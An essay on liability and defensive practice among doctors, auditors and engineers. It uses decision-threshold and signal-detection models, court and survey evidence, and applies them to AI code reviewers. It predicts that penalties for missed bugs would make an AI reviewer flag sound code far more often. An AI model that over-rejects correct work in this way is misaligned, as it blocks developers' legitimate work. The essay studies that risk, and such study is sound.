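# Liability and excess caution in professional and AI reviewers

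## Reviewers, their two kinds of error, and which one leads to a lawsuit

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm that one's conduct causes. Much of it falls on people whose job is to make judgments, such as doctors deciding whether a symptom needs a scan, auditors deciding whether a company's accounts deserve a clean report, and engineers deciding whether a beam is thick enough. Supporters of liability expect it to make these people careful, while critics say it makes them overcautious, so that they order needless scans and specify needless steel. In American medicine, this complaint was already more than two decades old when the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, examined it in *Defensive Medicine and Medical Malpractice* (1994). In the 1992 presidential debates, President Bush blamed lawsuits for adding $25 billion to $50 billion to the cost of care.

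Software developers now also use AI systems to review some of their colleagues' code and approve it or object. Whoever trains or buys such a system has to decide how heavily to penalise its mistakes. One prediction from the professional record is that penalties modelled on liability would increase an AI reviewer's rejections of sound work by more than they reduced the faults it missed.

### Four outcomes

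A reviewer here is a person or system that judges work or a case made by others and can either pass it or object by rejecting or flagging it. Since the item is either sound or faulty, there are four possible outcomes, and two are errors, passing a faulty item and objecting to a sound one.

| | Sound item | Faulty item |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer passes it** | Correct pass | Missed defect |
| **Reviewer rejects or flags it** | False rejection | Correct rejection |

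An auditor who has substantial doubt whether a company can stay in business over the coming period must say so in the audit report. Accountants call this a going-concern opinion. Audit researchers call it a Type I error, or false rejection, when the company survives despite such an opinion, and a Type II error, or missed defect, when a company fails after receiving a clean report.

A doctor passes a patient by finding nothing to follow up, and rejects by ordering a biopsy, a referral or a hospital admission. A design engineer passes a structure as drawn or rejects it by asking for more material. A false rejection adds strength the building never needed, and hardly anyone notices the error because the building stands. An AI code reviewer approves a proposed change to a program or reports a bug, and its false rejection is a bug report on correct code.

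The analogy with reviewers fits doctors and engineers only loosely. A treating doctor also carries out the treatment, so a "rejection" may be an operation with its own dangers. An engineer is often judging their own design and can settle a doubt by adding steel. Auditors and code reviewers can only report a doubt to someone else. Radiologists are closer to auditors than to surgeons, because they read images and leave the treatment to colleagues.

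Reviewers seldom know for certain that an item is faulty, so they estimate the probability of a defect and reject the item if that estimate exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more defects but also rejects more sound items. Discrimination is how well the reviewer tells sound items from faulty ones, regardless of the threshold. Better discrimination can reduce both kinds of error at once, whereas moving the threshold alone reduces one kind and increases the other.

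Breast-cancer screening illustrates the tradeoff between the two kinds of error. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a retrospective study of 400 biopsies that followed screening mammograms. Raising the threshold to exclude the 126 least suspicious cases would have avoided 121 needless biopsies and missed five cancers. When two groups of reviewers differ, the cause is harder to identify. Of 280 biopsies on patients whose mammograms the staff of a Boston teaching hospital had read, 26.1% found a malignancy, compared with 16.7% of 981 that began with radiologists elsewhere. The outside radiologists may have had a lower threshold, out of fear of lawsuits or for some other reason, or they may have been less skilled at reading the images or seen different patients. Meyer and colleagues, who collected the figures, did not investigate which, and the share of rejections that turn out to be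 justified is not enough to tell.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Where a reviewer sets the threshold depends partly on what each error costs the reviewer, and the law loads those costs unevenly. Most claims against professionals allege negligence. As the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) sets out, the plaintiff (the person suing) must ordinarily prove four things:

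- the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, which for a doctor means meeting the standard of care and prudence prevailing in the medical community;
- the defendant breached that duty;
- the plaintiff suffered an injury that the law recognises;
- the breach caused the injury.

Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated that sort of result. *The Anatomy of a Malpractice Lawsuit* describes a patient who suffers malignant hyperthermia, a rare and dangerous reaction, during a breast reduction. The reaction would not have happened without the operation, but surgeons and anaesthetists cannot always predict it.

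A missed defect is not in itself negligence, since a careful doctor can be wrong. *The Analysis of Medical Malpractice Litigation Related to Diagnosis of Headache*, a Japanese study, makes this point and adds that the filing of malpractice suits has correlated poorly with findings of negligence. A reviewer who wants to avoid a lawsuit therefore has reason to fear missing a defect, even after a careful review.

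When a reviewer misses a defect, the other elements of a claim also tend to be present. A patient whose tumour went undiagnosed has a physical injury, a medical record and a doctor who owed a duty. According to *Critical Review of Oncologic Medical Malpractice Claims Against Orthopaedic Surgeons*, failure to diagnose tends to be the main reason for litigation across medical specialties. Similarly, the Journal of Accountancy reported that in one professional insurance programme, nearly 60% of the 2013 claims over financial-statement work concerned a misstatement or disclosure error that the accountant had failed to detect.

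The injured party may be someone other than the client. *Auditor Loses Privity Appeal* (Journal of Accountancy, 1999) describes a North Carolina case in which a textile firm sold on credit to a chain of fabric shops. The firm claimed it had relied on Price Waterhouse's clean opinion on the chain's accounts, and it sued the auditor after the chain failed. Courts limit such claims. USLegal's *Liability to Third Party* explains that when the case reached the state's Supreme Court, the judges made the auditor's liability depend on what it had known about who would rely on the audit.

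A false rejection is harder to fit to the same four elements. The cost often falls on an insurer that pays for one more scan, or on tenants who pay slightly more for an overbuilt block, and the reviewer may owe them no duty. Extra caution is difficult to call a breach when the profession itself tends toward caution. The injury is usually delay or lost money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses such as lost revenue. The error is also hard to prove, because a sound item that is rejected is never tested in use, whereas a faulty item that passes may eventually fail in public.

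The rule on economic loss cannot be the whole explanation, because investors who lose money on a failed company also suffer a purely economic loss, and they regularly sue auditors. American investors bring most of these suits in federal court under securities statutes, which exist to protect people who buy and sell shares. The provision they commonly use against auditors requires proof of fraud, which is harder to prove than carelessness. A company that objects to its auditor's doubts has no comparable statute and must rely mostly on its contract and state law.

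### What the record of lawsuits shows

The best figures on who sues come from auditing. *Who Got Sued?* (Palmrose, 1997) examined 655 public companies that declared bankruptcy between 1972 and 1992. The auditors of slightly under a fifth were sued. Of those lawsuits, 70% involved only unmodified reports, meaning reports without an added warning such as a going-concern paragraph. About 20% involved both modified and unmodified reports, and the remaining 10% involved only modified ones. Even in that last group, plaintiffs were not usually complaining of too much caution. They often alleged that the reports were wrong in some other way, such as by not disclosing that the accounts departed from accepted accounting rules.

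*Breaking bad news may deter suits* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2013) describes research by Steven Kaplan and David Williams that reached a compatible result with a different sample. They studied 147 financially stressed companies that had faced securities class actions between 1986 and 2009. They estimated the auditor's reporting decision and the investors' decision to sue together, because the risk of a suit affects the report and the report affects that risk. Auditors who had issued a going-concern report were less likely to be named as defendants and less likely to pay a settlement above $2 million.

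Both studies show that a warning protects the auditor, but neither shows directly that an unnecessary warning is free of legal risk. Every company in Palmrose's sample went bankrupt, so a going-concern opinion issued shortly before bankruptcy was not a false rejection, and Kaplan and Williams started with companies already in litigation. The evidence that unnecessary warnings are legally safe is mostly an absence of cases, plus the advice that practitioners give each other. According to the Journal of Accountancy, clients do sometimes blame an auditor for withholding a report, but defending that claim "is preferred to defending a report that, perhaps, should not have been issued".

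Even a weak suit is expensive. Between 40% and 50% of the suits against large audit firms that Palmorose studied ended in dismissal or in a settlement to which the auditor contributed nothing. These suits lasted 3.7 years on average, and the customary estimate of defence costs is $1 million a year. Most doctors have insurance, and the Office of Technology Assessment put their typical loss at a few days of practice per claim. But doctors overestimate their risk of being sued. In a 1989 survey, New York physicians guessed that about 19.5% of their specialty faced a suit each year, when the true figure was 6.6%. Reviewers' thresholds presumably depend on the risk they perceive.

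False rejections hurt an auditor in a different way. A going-concern report can lead shareholders to sell and provoke a backlash from creditors, so clients press hard against it, and an auditor who issues one may lose the client. This commercial pressure may have set the cost ratio (what a missed defect costs the reviewer, divided by what a false rejection costs the reviewer) too low, and the law raises it.

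Excess caution can also lead to a lawsuit, although this is the exception. *Federal Judge Ideology and the Converging Reporting Incentives*, a study of American auditors, lists a lawsuit by the client among the likely consequences of an unjustified going-concern opinion, but this is an assumption in its model and it cites no case. Medicine is a firmer example, because a needless procedure can injure the patient, who then has grounds to sue for negligence. Fear of such lawsuits pushes doctors towards doing less. In the US military health system, doctors immune from suit performed about 4% more Caesarean sections than doctors whom patients could sue, according to MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?*.

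An AI code reviewer doesn't fit this scheme well, because no court can collect damages from a model. Any legal penalty would fall on the firm that sells or runs it. The model would face only a substitute, such as points deducted in training or an instruction that sets a penalty for each missed bug. Many bugs cause only lost revenue, so the victims of a missed bug may be able to sue only under a contract. If a bug caused physical injury and a court treated the reviewer as a product, a commercial seller could owe damages for a defect however careful it had been.

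### Flagging too much and walking away

Defensive practice is when professionals make decisions to lower their risk of a lawsuit or blame rather than to serve the client, patient or public. It takes two forms. The first adds reviewing, through extra tests, consultations and hospital admissions made just in case. Medical researchers call this assurance behaviour, or positive defensive medicine. The second, avoidance, reduces reviewing because professionals refuse or drop risky patients, clients or jobs. The usual example is family doctors who stop delivering babies because of the insurance premiums.

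The table of four outcomes leaves out avoidance. An auditor who resigns from a shaky company has neither passed nor rejected its accounts, and a study that counts errors among the remaining clients may show an improvement. Not every professional can avoid risky cases. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a survey of emergency physicians in Türkiye, found that anxiety about lawsuits was associated with more assurance behaviour but had no significant association with avoidance, as one would expect of doctors who cannot choose their patients.

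Motive defines defensive practice, and motive is hard to observe. The Office of Technology Assessment counted an act as defensive if avoiding liability was the primary reason, even when the doctor had other reasons too. The doctor could even be unaware of the motive, because a habit that began as self-protection had become part of ordinary training. An act could also be useful and still count, since some defensive tests find disease. Calling a practice defensive therefore leaves open whether liability reduces missed defects.

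### Three readings of one claim

The prediction that penalties raise false rejections more than they lower missed defects can be true of the number of errors but false of the error rates. Suppose a reviewer judges 1,000 items, of which 900 are sound and 100 faulty, and a new penalty makes it warier. It now rejects 15% of the sound items, up from 10%, and passes 20% of the faulty ones, down from 30%. There are 45 more false rejections and only 10 fewer missed defects, but the false rejection rate rises by 5 percentage points while the rate of missed defects falls by 10.

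The claim holds for the number of errors, with 45 more false rejections and only 10 fewer missed defects, but not for error rates, because the false-rejection rate has risen by five percentage points while the missed-defect rate has fallen by ten. The penalty does net good only if a missed defect does more than 4.5 times the damage of a false rejection.

The count is the easiest reading to satisfy. Where faults are rare, there are many more sound items to reject, so almost any increase in caution will meet it. The harm-weighted reading matters most to the public but is the hardest to apply, since people disagree about the weights. *The occurrence, types, reasons, and mitigation strategies of defensive medicine among physicians*, a review of the medical literature, treats avoidance as harmful to patients and assurance behaviour as usually not harmful. That seems to understate the harm of assurance,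 since a biopsy hurts and its scar can make a later cancer harder to find. Still, few people would weigh the 121 needless biopsies in the mammogram study one for one against the five missed cancers.

To test any of the readings, a study must measure both error rates under at least two levels of liability and establish afterwards which items were sound. Few studies do all of this. Surveys typically ask doctors about the tests they order, but seldom record what the tests found. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compares American military patients who can sue with those who cannot, so liability does differ, but it measures spending and health outcomes, not errors. In 1994 the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that nobody had carefully studied whether malpractice law deters poor care, which is the half of the question that concerns missed defects.

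Auditing comes closest to letting us measure both kinds of error, because whether a company later goes bankrupt shows roughly whether its auditor was right. *Federal Judge Ideology and the Converging Reporting Incentives* reports both error rates across federal court circuits whose judges differ in their sympathy for investors who sue. Bankruptcy is an imperfect test, since a company that survives by luck counts as sound, and if a company fails because the auditor's warning frightened its lenders, the warning counts as correct.

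Such comparisons also measure only the difference between stronger and weaker liability. The Office of Technology Assessment suspected that doctors facing a small risk of a lawsuit are nearly as defensive as those facing a large risk. If so, a study can find almost no difference between the two groups even though both order far more tests than they would if they faced no risk of a lawsuit.

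## Models of how a penalty for missed defects changes the decision

A small risk of a lawsuit could change reviewers' behaviour almost as much as a large one, depending on how they weigh missed defects against false alarms when setting a threshold for flagging a defect. Decision theory has a standard formula for setting this threshold.

### The threshold

Suppose a reviewer believes that an item has probability p of being faulty. Passing the item carries a chance p of missing a defect, which costs the reviewer an amount C_MD. Rejecting it carries a chance 1 − p of a false rejection, which costs C_FR. Correct decisions cost nothing. The reviewer does better to reject when p × C_MD is greater than (1 − p) × C_FR, and the two sides are equal at the threshold:

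$$p^* = \frac{C_{FR}}{C_{FR} + C_{MD}}$$

In this model, the probability of a defect above which a reviewer should reject depends only on how harmful a missed defect is relative to a false alarm. If the two are equally harmful, the reviewer should reject whatever is more likely faulty than sound. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* calculates that if a missed cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary procedure, the threshold is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. A 5% threshold corresponds to a ratio of 19.

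The formula can also be used to work out how someone weighs the two errors from the risk at which they would act. According to *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not at a lower one, must regard a missed cancer as four times as bad as a needless biopsy. Two clinicians can therefore agree about a patient's risk and still disagree about what to do, as Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) note in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, a study of emergency triage.

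Costs can also vary from item to item. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, imagines a bank deciding whether to approve credit-card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2%. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20 because the customer is annoyed. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%. Damages in a lawsuit also grow with the harm, so liability gives reviewers a reason to be strictest where a mistake would do the most harm, while a flat penalty for every missed bug doesn't give an AI reviewer that reason.

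### The auditor's version

*Federal Judge Ideology and the Converging Reporting Incentives* applies the formula to going-concern opinions. A false rejection costs the auditor L_I, which includes lost business. A missed defect leads to a lawsuit with probability λ, which puts wealth W at risk. The expected cost of the missed defect is λW, so the threshold becomes:

$$p^* = \frac{L_I}{\lambda W + L_I}$$

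Suppose the wealth at risk is 50 times L_I. If 2% of missed failures lead to a lawsuit, the cost ratio is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If 20% do, the ratio is 10 and the threshold is 9.1%. If all do, the ratio is 50 and the threshold is 2.0%. Raising the risk of a suit from 2% to 20% lowers the threshold by 41 percentage points, while raising it from 20% to 100% lowers it by only 7. The Office of Technology Assessment suspected this pattern. But a small change in a low threshold can affect many items, because reviewers assign most sound items a low probability of being faulty.

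In the model, the largest accounting firms also have lower thresholds than small firms facing the same risk of a suit, because they have more to lose. The paper argues that tougher courts would widen this gap unless the large firms had already faced a higher risk of suits. Under the formula, however, the gap narrows once lawsuits are at all common. If the large firm's wealth at risk is 50 times L_I and the small firm's is 10 times, the gap between their thresholds is 33 percentage points when λ is 2%, 24 points when it is 20%, and 7 points when a suit is certain. The narrowing gap that the paper looks for in American audit reports could therefore occur even if both groups started with the same risk.

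### What one more caught defect costs

When the threshold falls slightly, the reviewer starts rejecting items that were just below it. At a threshold of 20%, one in five of those items is faulty, provided the reviewer's estimates are accurate, so each further defect caught comes with four false rejections. At any threshold p\*, the number of false rejections per further defect caught is (1 − p\*)/p\*, which equals the cost ratio. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* uses the same ratio to weigh missed heart patients against needless referrals.

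This holds however the evidence is distributed. It means that any reviewer who gives more weight to a missed defect than to a false rejection is already so cautious that extra caution adds more false rejections than it prevents missed defects.

The total effect of a large penalty depends on how good the reviewer's evidence is, so we need a model of that evidence. Psychologists who study perception use signal detection theory, which *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* describes. In the standard version, every item gives the reviewer a score, and the scores of sound and faulty items follow two bell curves of equal width. The reviewer rejects every item that scores above a cut-off, and rewards and penalties move this cut-off. The reviewer's discrimination is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations, and it increases with better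 evidence.

Take 1,000 items, of which 100 are faulty, and a separation of 1.5 standard deviations. The reviewer knows that sound items outnumber faulty ones by nine to one and combines this with the score. If d is the separation and R the cost ratio, the best cut-off, measured from the centre of the sound items' curve, is:

$$\text{cut-off} = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{\ln(9/R)}{d}$$

The cut-offs are 2.21, 0.68 and −0.39 for cost ratios of 1, 10 and 50. Each error rate is the share of a curve that falls on the wrong side of the cut-off. The last row of the table is for a reviewer with better evidence.

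| Separation | Cost ratio | Threshold | False rejections (of 900 sound items) | Missed defects (of 100 faulty items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 50% | 12 (1.3%) | 76 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 9.1% | 223 (24.8%) | 21 |
| 1.5 | 50 | 2.0% | 588 (65.3%) | 3 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 9.1% | 102 (11.4%) | 10 |

When the cost ratio rises from 1 to 10 and the evidence stays the same, the reviewer makes 211 more false rejections and misses about 55 fewer defects. The prediction that false rejections rise more than misses fall is therefore right by count. It is wrong by rate, because the false-rejection rate rises by 23.5 percentage points while the miss rate falls by about 55. Raising the ratio from 10 to 50 adds about 365 false rejections, or 40.5 points, and catches only 18 more defects, so the prediction is right by both measures.

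Once the cost ratio exceeds 9, raising it further increases the false-rejection rate by more than it reduces the miss rate. The threshold is 9 because there are nine sound items for every faulty one, so one false rejection changes the false-rejection rate by only a ninth as much as one missed defect changes the miss rate. In general, the threshold equals the odds that an item is sound. If only one item in 100 were faulty, it would be 99.

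### When the penalty buys effort

So far, the penalty has moved only the threshold. The auditor model assumes this, because it starts when the auditor has finished testing and only has to write the opinion. But a penalty may also lead reviewers to spend longer on each scan, ask for a second reading or test more of a company's accounts. In the model, that extra effort moves the curves further apart.

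If a reviewer with a cost ratio of 10 makes more effort and raises the separation from 1.5 to 2.5, false rejections fall from 223 to 102 and missed defects from 21 to 10. But before the penalty, with a cost ratio of 1 and a separation of 1.5, the reviewer made only 12 false rejections. Together, the penalty and the effort add 90 false rejections and remove 66 missed defects, so the prediction still holds by count. If the effort raised the separation to 3, the reviewer would make 64 false rejections and miss 6 defects, and the prediction would fail even by count. To keep false rejections at 12, the separation would have to triple to about 4.5.

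A penalty for missed defects can give the reviewer a strong reason to look harder, but only up to a point. If a false rejection costs the reviewer one unit, then at a cost ratio of 1, strengthening the evidence from a separation of 1.5 to 2.5 reduces the cost of the reviewer's errors by only 38 units. At a cost ratio of 10, it reduces that cost by about 230 units, from about 430 to 200. At a cost ratio of 10,000, the reduction is only about 29 units, because the reviewer rejects almost everything with either kind of evidence.

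### Justified and excess caution

Caution is excessive when a reviewer gives missed defects more weight, relative to false rejections, than the harms to everyone affected justify. A rise in false rejections does not prove excess caution, because a reviewer who previously cared too little about missed defects should reject more.

Suppose that a false rejection does society one unit of harm, a missed defect does ten, and the separation of the reviewer's evidence stays at 1.5. A reviewer with a cost ratio of 1 then does about 775 units of harm, one with a ratio of 10 does 430, and one with a ratio of 50 does 617. The reviewer with a ratio of 50 is far too cautious, with 588 false rejections, but still does less harm than the reviewer with a ratio of 1. If a missed defect did only three units of harm, the totals would be 241, 285 and 596, and the reviewer with a ratio of 1 would do the least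 harm.

If courts award exactly the harm done and only some victims sue, a missed defect costs the reviewer less than it costs society, so damages alone do not push the reviewer's cost ratio above society's. Excess caution in a simple choice between passing and rejecting must have another source, most obviously that reviewers bear little of the cost of their false rejections. Suppose that a missed disease costs society 10 units and a needless scan costs it 1. The doctor is sued for one missed disease in five, so the expected cost of a miss to the doctor is 2 units. The doctor bears only a twentieth of the cost of the scan because an insurer pays the rest. The doctor's cost ratio is therefore 2 to 0.05, or 40, which is four times society's ratio of 10.

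The other source is costs that damages do not measure, such as distress and lost reputation. *Is the Defensive Use of Diagnostic Tests Good for Patients, or Bad?* (DeKay and Asch, 1998) adds the physician's liability risk to the threshold model to judge how defensive testing affects patients. It considers any reduction in liability from testing separately. This separation is useful because a doctor may want the legal protection of having ordered a test even when the result is unlikely to change the treatment.

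### Uncertain legal standards

Defendants often cannot tell in advance how much care a court will consider reasonable. Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) showed that this uncertainty can lead defendants to take more care than is worthwhile for society, which economists call over-compliance, or to take too little. The theory appeared in a journal in 1986 as *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*.

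Their defendant chooses a level of risk, x. Higher risk saves the defendant money but does expected harm L(x) to other people. F(x) is the probability that a court will find this level of risk unreasonable, in which case the defendant pays for all the harm. At the level of risk that is best for society, the defendant's incentive to take more risk is:

$$[1 - F(x^*)]\,L'(x^*) - F'(x^*)\,L(x^*)$$

The first term reflects the chance of escaping liability, which makes the defendant careless. The second reflects how a little more care reduces the chance of having to pay at all, which makes the defendant cautious. If the second term is larger, the defendant over-complies.

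Suppose an engineer is deciding how strong to make a floor. A failure would cost $10 million, so lowering the risk of failure by 1 in 1,000 saves society $10,000 in expected harm. The best risk for society is 4 in 1,000, but the engineer thinks a court's standard is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2 and 6 in 1,000. At a risk of 4 in 1,000, the expected harm is $40,000 and the chance of being found careless is 50%, so the expected liability is $20,000. At 3 in 1,000, the expected harm is $30,000 and the chance is 25%, so the expected liability is $7,500. The engineer will therefore pay up to the difference, $12,500, for a precaution worth $10,000 to society. If only one victim in ten sued, the precaution would save the engineer $1,250, and the engineer would take too little care.

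The result does not require judges to be biased towards strictness, since the engineer's range of standards is centred on the right one. Calfee and Craswell also showed that risk aversion strengthens the incentive to over-comply.

The main dispute is over the size of the damages. *Legal Error*, an encyclopaedia entry (Schwartz 1998), explains Marcel Kahan and Mark Grady's objection that careless defendants owe only for the harm that proper care would have prevented. In Kahan's example, a ten-foot fence around a cricket ground is best for society, but every court wrongly demands eleven feet. An owner who builds ten feet pays only for injuries from balls that would have cleared ten feet but not eleven. Because ten feet is best, the extra foot costs more than those injuries, so the owner does not build it. Under this rule, the engineer's expected liability falls only from $5,000 to $1,250 when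 the risk falls from 4 to 3 in 1,000. That $3,750 saving is well below the precaution's $10,000 value, so the engineer takes too little care.

Schwartz finds the objection persuasive in principle but thinks courts often ignore it when nobody can say which injuries proper care would have prevented. It is much easier, for example, to tell whether a higher fence would have stopped a ball than whether a slower car would have missed a pedestrian. Schwartz also notes that hardly any evidence exists about how often courts make errors or how injurers respond to them.

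The objection seems strong for a reviewer who can only pass or reject an item. If a doctor passes a patient who has cancer, a biopsy would probably have found it, and damages for the delay cover only harm that the biopsy would have prevented. Uncertainty about the standard then only weakens liability, as in the scan example, and any excess caution must arise because the reviewer loses little by rejecting a sound item. Uncertain standards better explain over-compliance where the defendant chooses a level of care and some risk always remains, as with the engineer's floor or the number of transactions an auditor decides to test.

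### Insurance, limited wealth and fear of losing the client

Insurance, limited wealth and fear of losing the client are common in professional work, and each makes reviewers more lenient by raising the threshold. In the auditor's formula, the first two reduce W and the third increases L_I.

An auditor whose wealth at risk is 50 times L_I and whose chance of being sued is 20% has a cost ratio of 10, so the threshold for issuing a warning is 9.1%. If insurance pays four-fifths of any judgment, the ratio falls to 2 and the threshold rises to 33%. An uninsured firm with a fifth of the wealth also has a 33% threshold, because a court cannot collect more than the firm has. If the client also threatens to leave, and this doubles the cost of a false rejection, the ratio falls to 1 and the threshold rises to 50%.

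An auditor in this position needs a stronger penalty just to be as cautious as an uninsured auditor. Whether liability produces excess caution therefore depends on what else influences the reviewer. Doctors face little pressure against ordering another test, because patients rarely object.

### Penalties on both errors

The designer of an AI reviewer can penalise false rejections as well, which courts rarely do. If K_FR and K_MD are the added penalties for a false rejection and a missed defect, the threshold is:

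$$p^* = \frac{C_{FR} + K_{FR}}{C_{FR} + K_{FR} + C_{MD} + K_{MD}}$$

A reviewer whose own costs are 1 for a false rejection and 10 for a missed defect has a threshold of 9.1%. Adding a penalty of 10 to each error raises the costs to 11 and 20 and the threshold to about 35%. Equal penalties move the cost ratio towards 1, which is a poor choice if missed defects are worse. Penalties in proportion to society's costs move it towards society's ratio. If society's cost for a missed defect is four times its cost for a false rejection, penalties of 100 for a false rejection and 400 for a missed defect make the threshold 19.8%, very close to society's 20%, and the reviewer's own costs have little effect on it.

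Elkan points out that multiplying every cost by the same number changes no decision, because it only changes the units. But it does change the value of effort. If the costs in the worked example double from 1 and 10 to 2 and 20, the threshold stays at 9.1%, while improving separation from 1.5 to 2.5 becomes worth about 460 units instead of 230. Larger penalties on both errors can therefore lead a reviewer to gather better evidence without making them quicker to reject. This is their main theoretical advantage over liability, which makes effort more valuable only by also raising the cost ratio.

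Calfee and Craswell describe a legal rule that also works in both directions. Defendants who take less care than the standard pay for the additional harm, and those who take more receive a payment for the harm they prevent. Uncertainty about the standard then doesn't distort the incentive, because wherever the court sets it, one more step of care benefits the defendant by exactly the amount it saves society. They explain that no legal system does this because of the cost of bringing every defendant to court, including the careful ones.

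That cost is much lower for a designer who tests an AI reviewer on items whose faults are already known. In ordinary use, however, false rejections often go unnoticed. Suppose the penalties are 4 for a missed defect and 1 for a false rejection, and the designer discovers every missed defect but only one false rejection in five. If the reviewer adapts to the penalties it receives, the effective ratio rises from 4 to 20, and the threshold falls from 20% to under 5%. The designer could correct for this by making the penalty for each discovered false rejection five times as large, but would first need to know how many go undiscovered.

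## Surveys of doctors and laboratory experiments with auditors

The designer of an AI reviewer chooses its penalties and can calculate the resulting threshold, but researchers can't look up a doctor's cost ratio, so most have asked doctors whether the risk of a lawsuit changes what they do. The share who say it does ranges from about one in twenty to nearly all, and much of the difference comes from how researchers asked the question.

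### What doctors report

In May 2003 David Studdert of the Harvard School of Public Health and his colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, including obstetrics, neurosurgery and radiology. Of a random sample of 1,333 doctors, 824 replied, according to AuntMinnie's *JAMA study defensive medicine fuels unneeded imaging exams* (2005). Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits* gives the main results. It says that 93% reported practising defensive medicine, and 92% reported assurance behaviour such as extra tests and referrals. In the previous three years, 42% had restricted their practice, for instance by giving up trauma surgery or avoiding patients who seemed likely to sue. Among those who described their latest defensive act, 43% reported a scan or other image that the patient did not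 need.

Chan reports in *Defensive Medicine Practices in Pennsylvania are Common* that 70% of the 148 emergency physicians surveyed "often" ordered more tests than the patient's condition called for, compared with 59% of doctors in the other specialties. Emergency physicians were less likely to avoid high-risk patients (13% against 39%), which fits the Turkish finding that doctors who cannot choose their patients respond to legal worry by ordering tests.

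Pennsylvania in 2003 was an extreme case. According to *Practicing defensive medicine not uncommon*, Studdert chose the state because claims and premiums had affected it so severely. Several insurers had recently left, and the others had raised their prices steeply.

Later surveys elsewhere give similar figures. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices* cites a pooled estimate that 75.8% of doctors worldwide practise defensive medicine. Ghozlan, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan*, found that 84.4% of 211 doctors practised it. But the average answer to their ten questions was 2.1 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"), so most of these doctors were not doing it very often.

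In Ethiopia, the share of doctors practicing defensively also falls once frequency is taken into account. Of 236 surgeons in *Practice of defensive medicine among surgeons in Ethiopia*, 74.2% reported some defensive practice, but only 60, a quarter of the sample, did it sometimes or often. *Defensive medicine practices as a result of malpractice claims* surveyed 1,797 Egyptian doctors, of whom 84.9% admitted ordering unnecessary tests. *Defensive medicine practices and workplace violence among physicians in tertiary healthcare settings* covered the whole careers of 340 doctors in Zagazig, Egypt, and 95.0% reported at least one defensive practice.

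The recent samples are also weaker than Studdert's. Ghozlan and colleagues recruited partly through Facebook and WhatsApp groups, so they could not calculate a response rate. Almost three-quarters of their respondents were aged 30 or under. The Turkish researchers recruited similarly.

### How the question changes the answer

In 1994 the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed 32 direct surveys of American doctors. The share who reported ordering extra tests because of liability ranged from 20% to 81%. Many of the questions were leading. In 1985, for example, the Texas Medical Association asked doctors whether the threat of malpractice suits made them feel "compelled to order more lab tests". Doctors who know that a survey is about malpractice may exaggerate in the hope of a political response, and doctors with a grievance are more likely to reply. In one survey, 51% of respondents had been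 sued, compared with 36% of non-respondents.

The Office tried to avoid these problems in its own surveys. It asked panels of specialists to write cases in which they expected fear of a lawsuit to matter. In nearly all of them, the patient probably had a minor complaint, with a small chance of something grave. In 1993 the Office and three professional societies mailed the cases to cardiologists, obstetricians and surgeons, with covering letters that described the survey as a study of clinical decision-making. For each case, the doctors chose what they would do and ticked their reasons, giving two ticks to the most important. Malpractice was one of the five reasons listed, so the doctors got a small prompt, but a much weaker one than the Texas doctors got.

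Depending on the case, between 5% and 29% of the doctors gave malpractice as the main reason for at least one action, and in six of the nine cases the figure was below 10%. The case with the highest figure involved a 15-year-old boy who fell off his skateboard, hit his head and skated home. He was light-headed and had a tender swelling, but his neurological examination was normal. Almost half the neurosurgeons would have ordered a CT scan of his head, and 45% of those would have done so mainly because of malpractice concerns.

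The nine cases offered 54 possible actions besides waiting. For the median action, 8% of the doctors who chose it did so mainly out of concern about malpractice. The Office had selected the cases to bring out defensive medicine, so it concluded that the share for diagnostic procedures in general must be even lower.

The 93% in Pennsylvania and the Office's 8% are compatible because the first is a share of doctors and the second is a share of decisions. If each of a doctor's orders independently has an 8% chance of being defensive, the chance that at least one of the next 30 is defensive is 92%. Doctors can therefore truthfully report practising defensive medicine even if they practise it on few patients.

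ECRI's *Study Highlights Disconnect in Physician Attitudes about Defensive Medicine and Actual Costs* (2014) describes a study in which 36 doctors at three hospitals rated each order they placed in a day from 0 (not at all defensive) to 4 (completely defensive). They rated 28% of the 4,215 orders as at least partly defensive, but completely defensive orders accounted for only 2.9% of the costs. These doctors could rate an order as partly defensive, whereas the Office counted an action only if concern about malpractice was the main reason for it.

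The Office's estimate could also be too low. Doctors may treat a written case as an exam and give textbook reasons, and they cannot report a motive they are unaware of. Almost two-thirds of the cardiologists would have admitted to hospital a healthy 50-year-old woman who had fainted in a hot, crowded church, although the panel thought a conservative approach acceptable. Only 10.8% of those who would have admitted her gave malpractice as the main reason, and most of the others thought admission medically necessary. They may have been right, or lawsuits may have influenced what their teachers taught them to consider necessary.

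### Why self-reports cannot identify excess caution

Doctors who report ordering "unnecessary" tests are giving their own opinion of whether the tests were needed. Ghozlan and colleagues note that they did not check the answers against patients' records. The Office concluded that most defensive medicine has some benefit, because fear of liability leads doctors to pursue very small risks, some of which turn out to be real.

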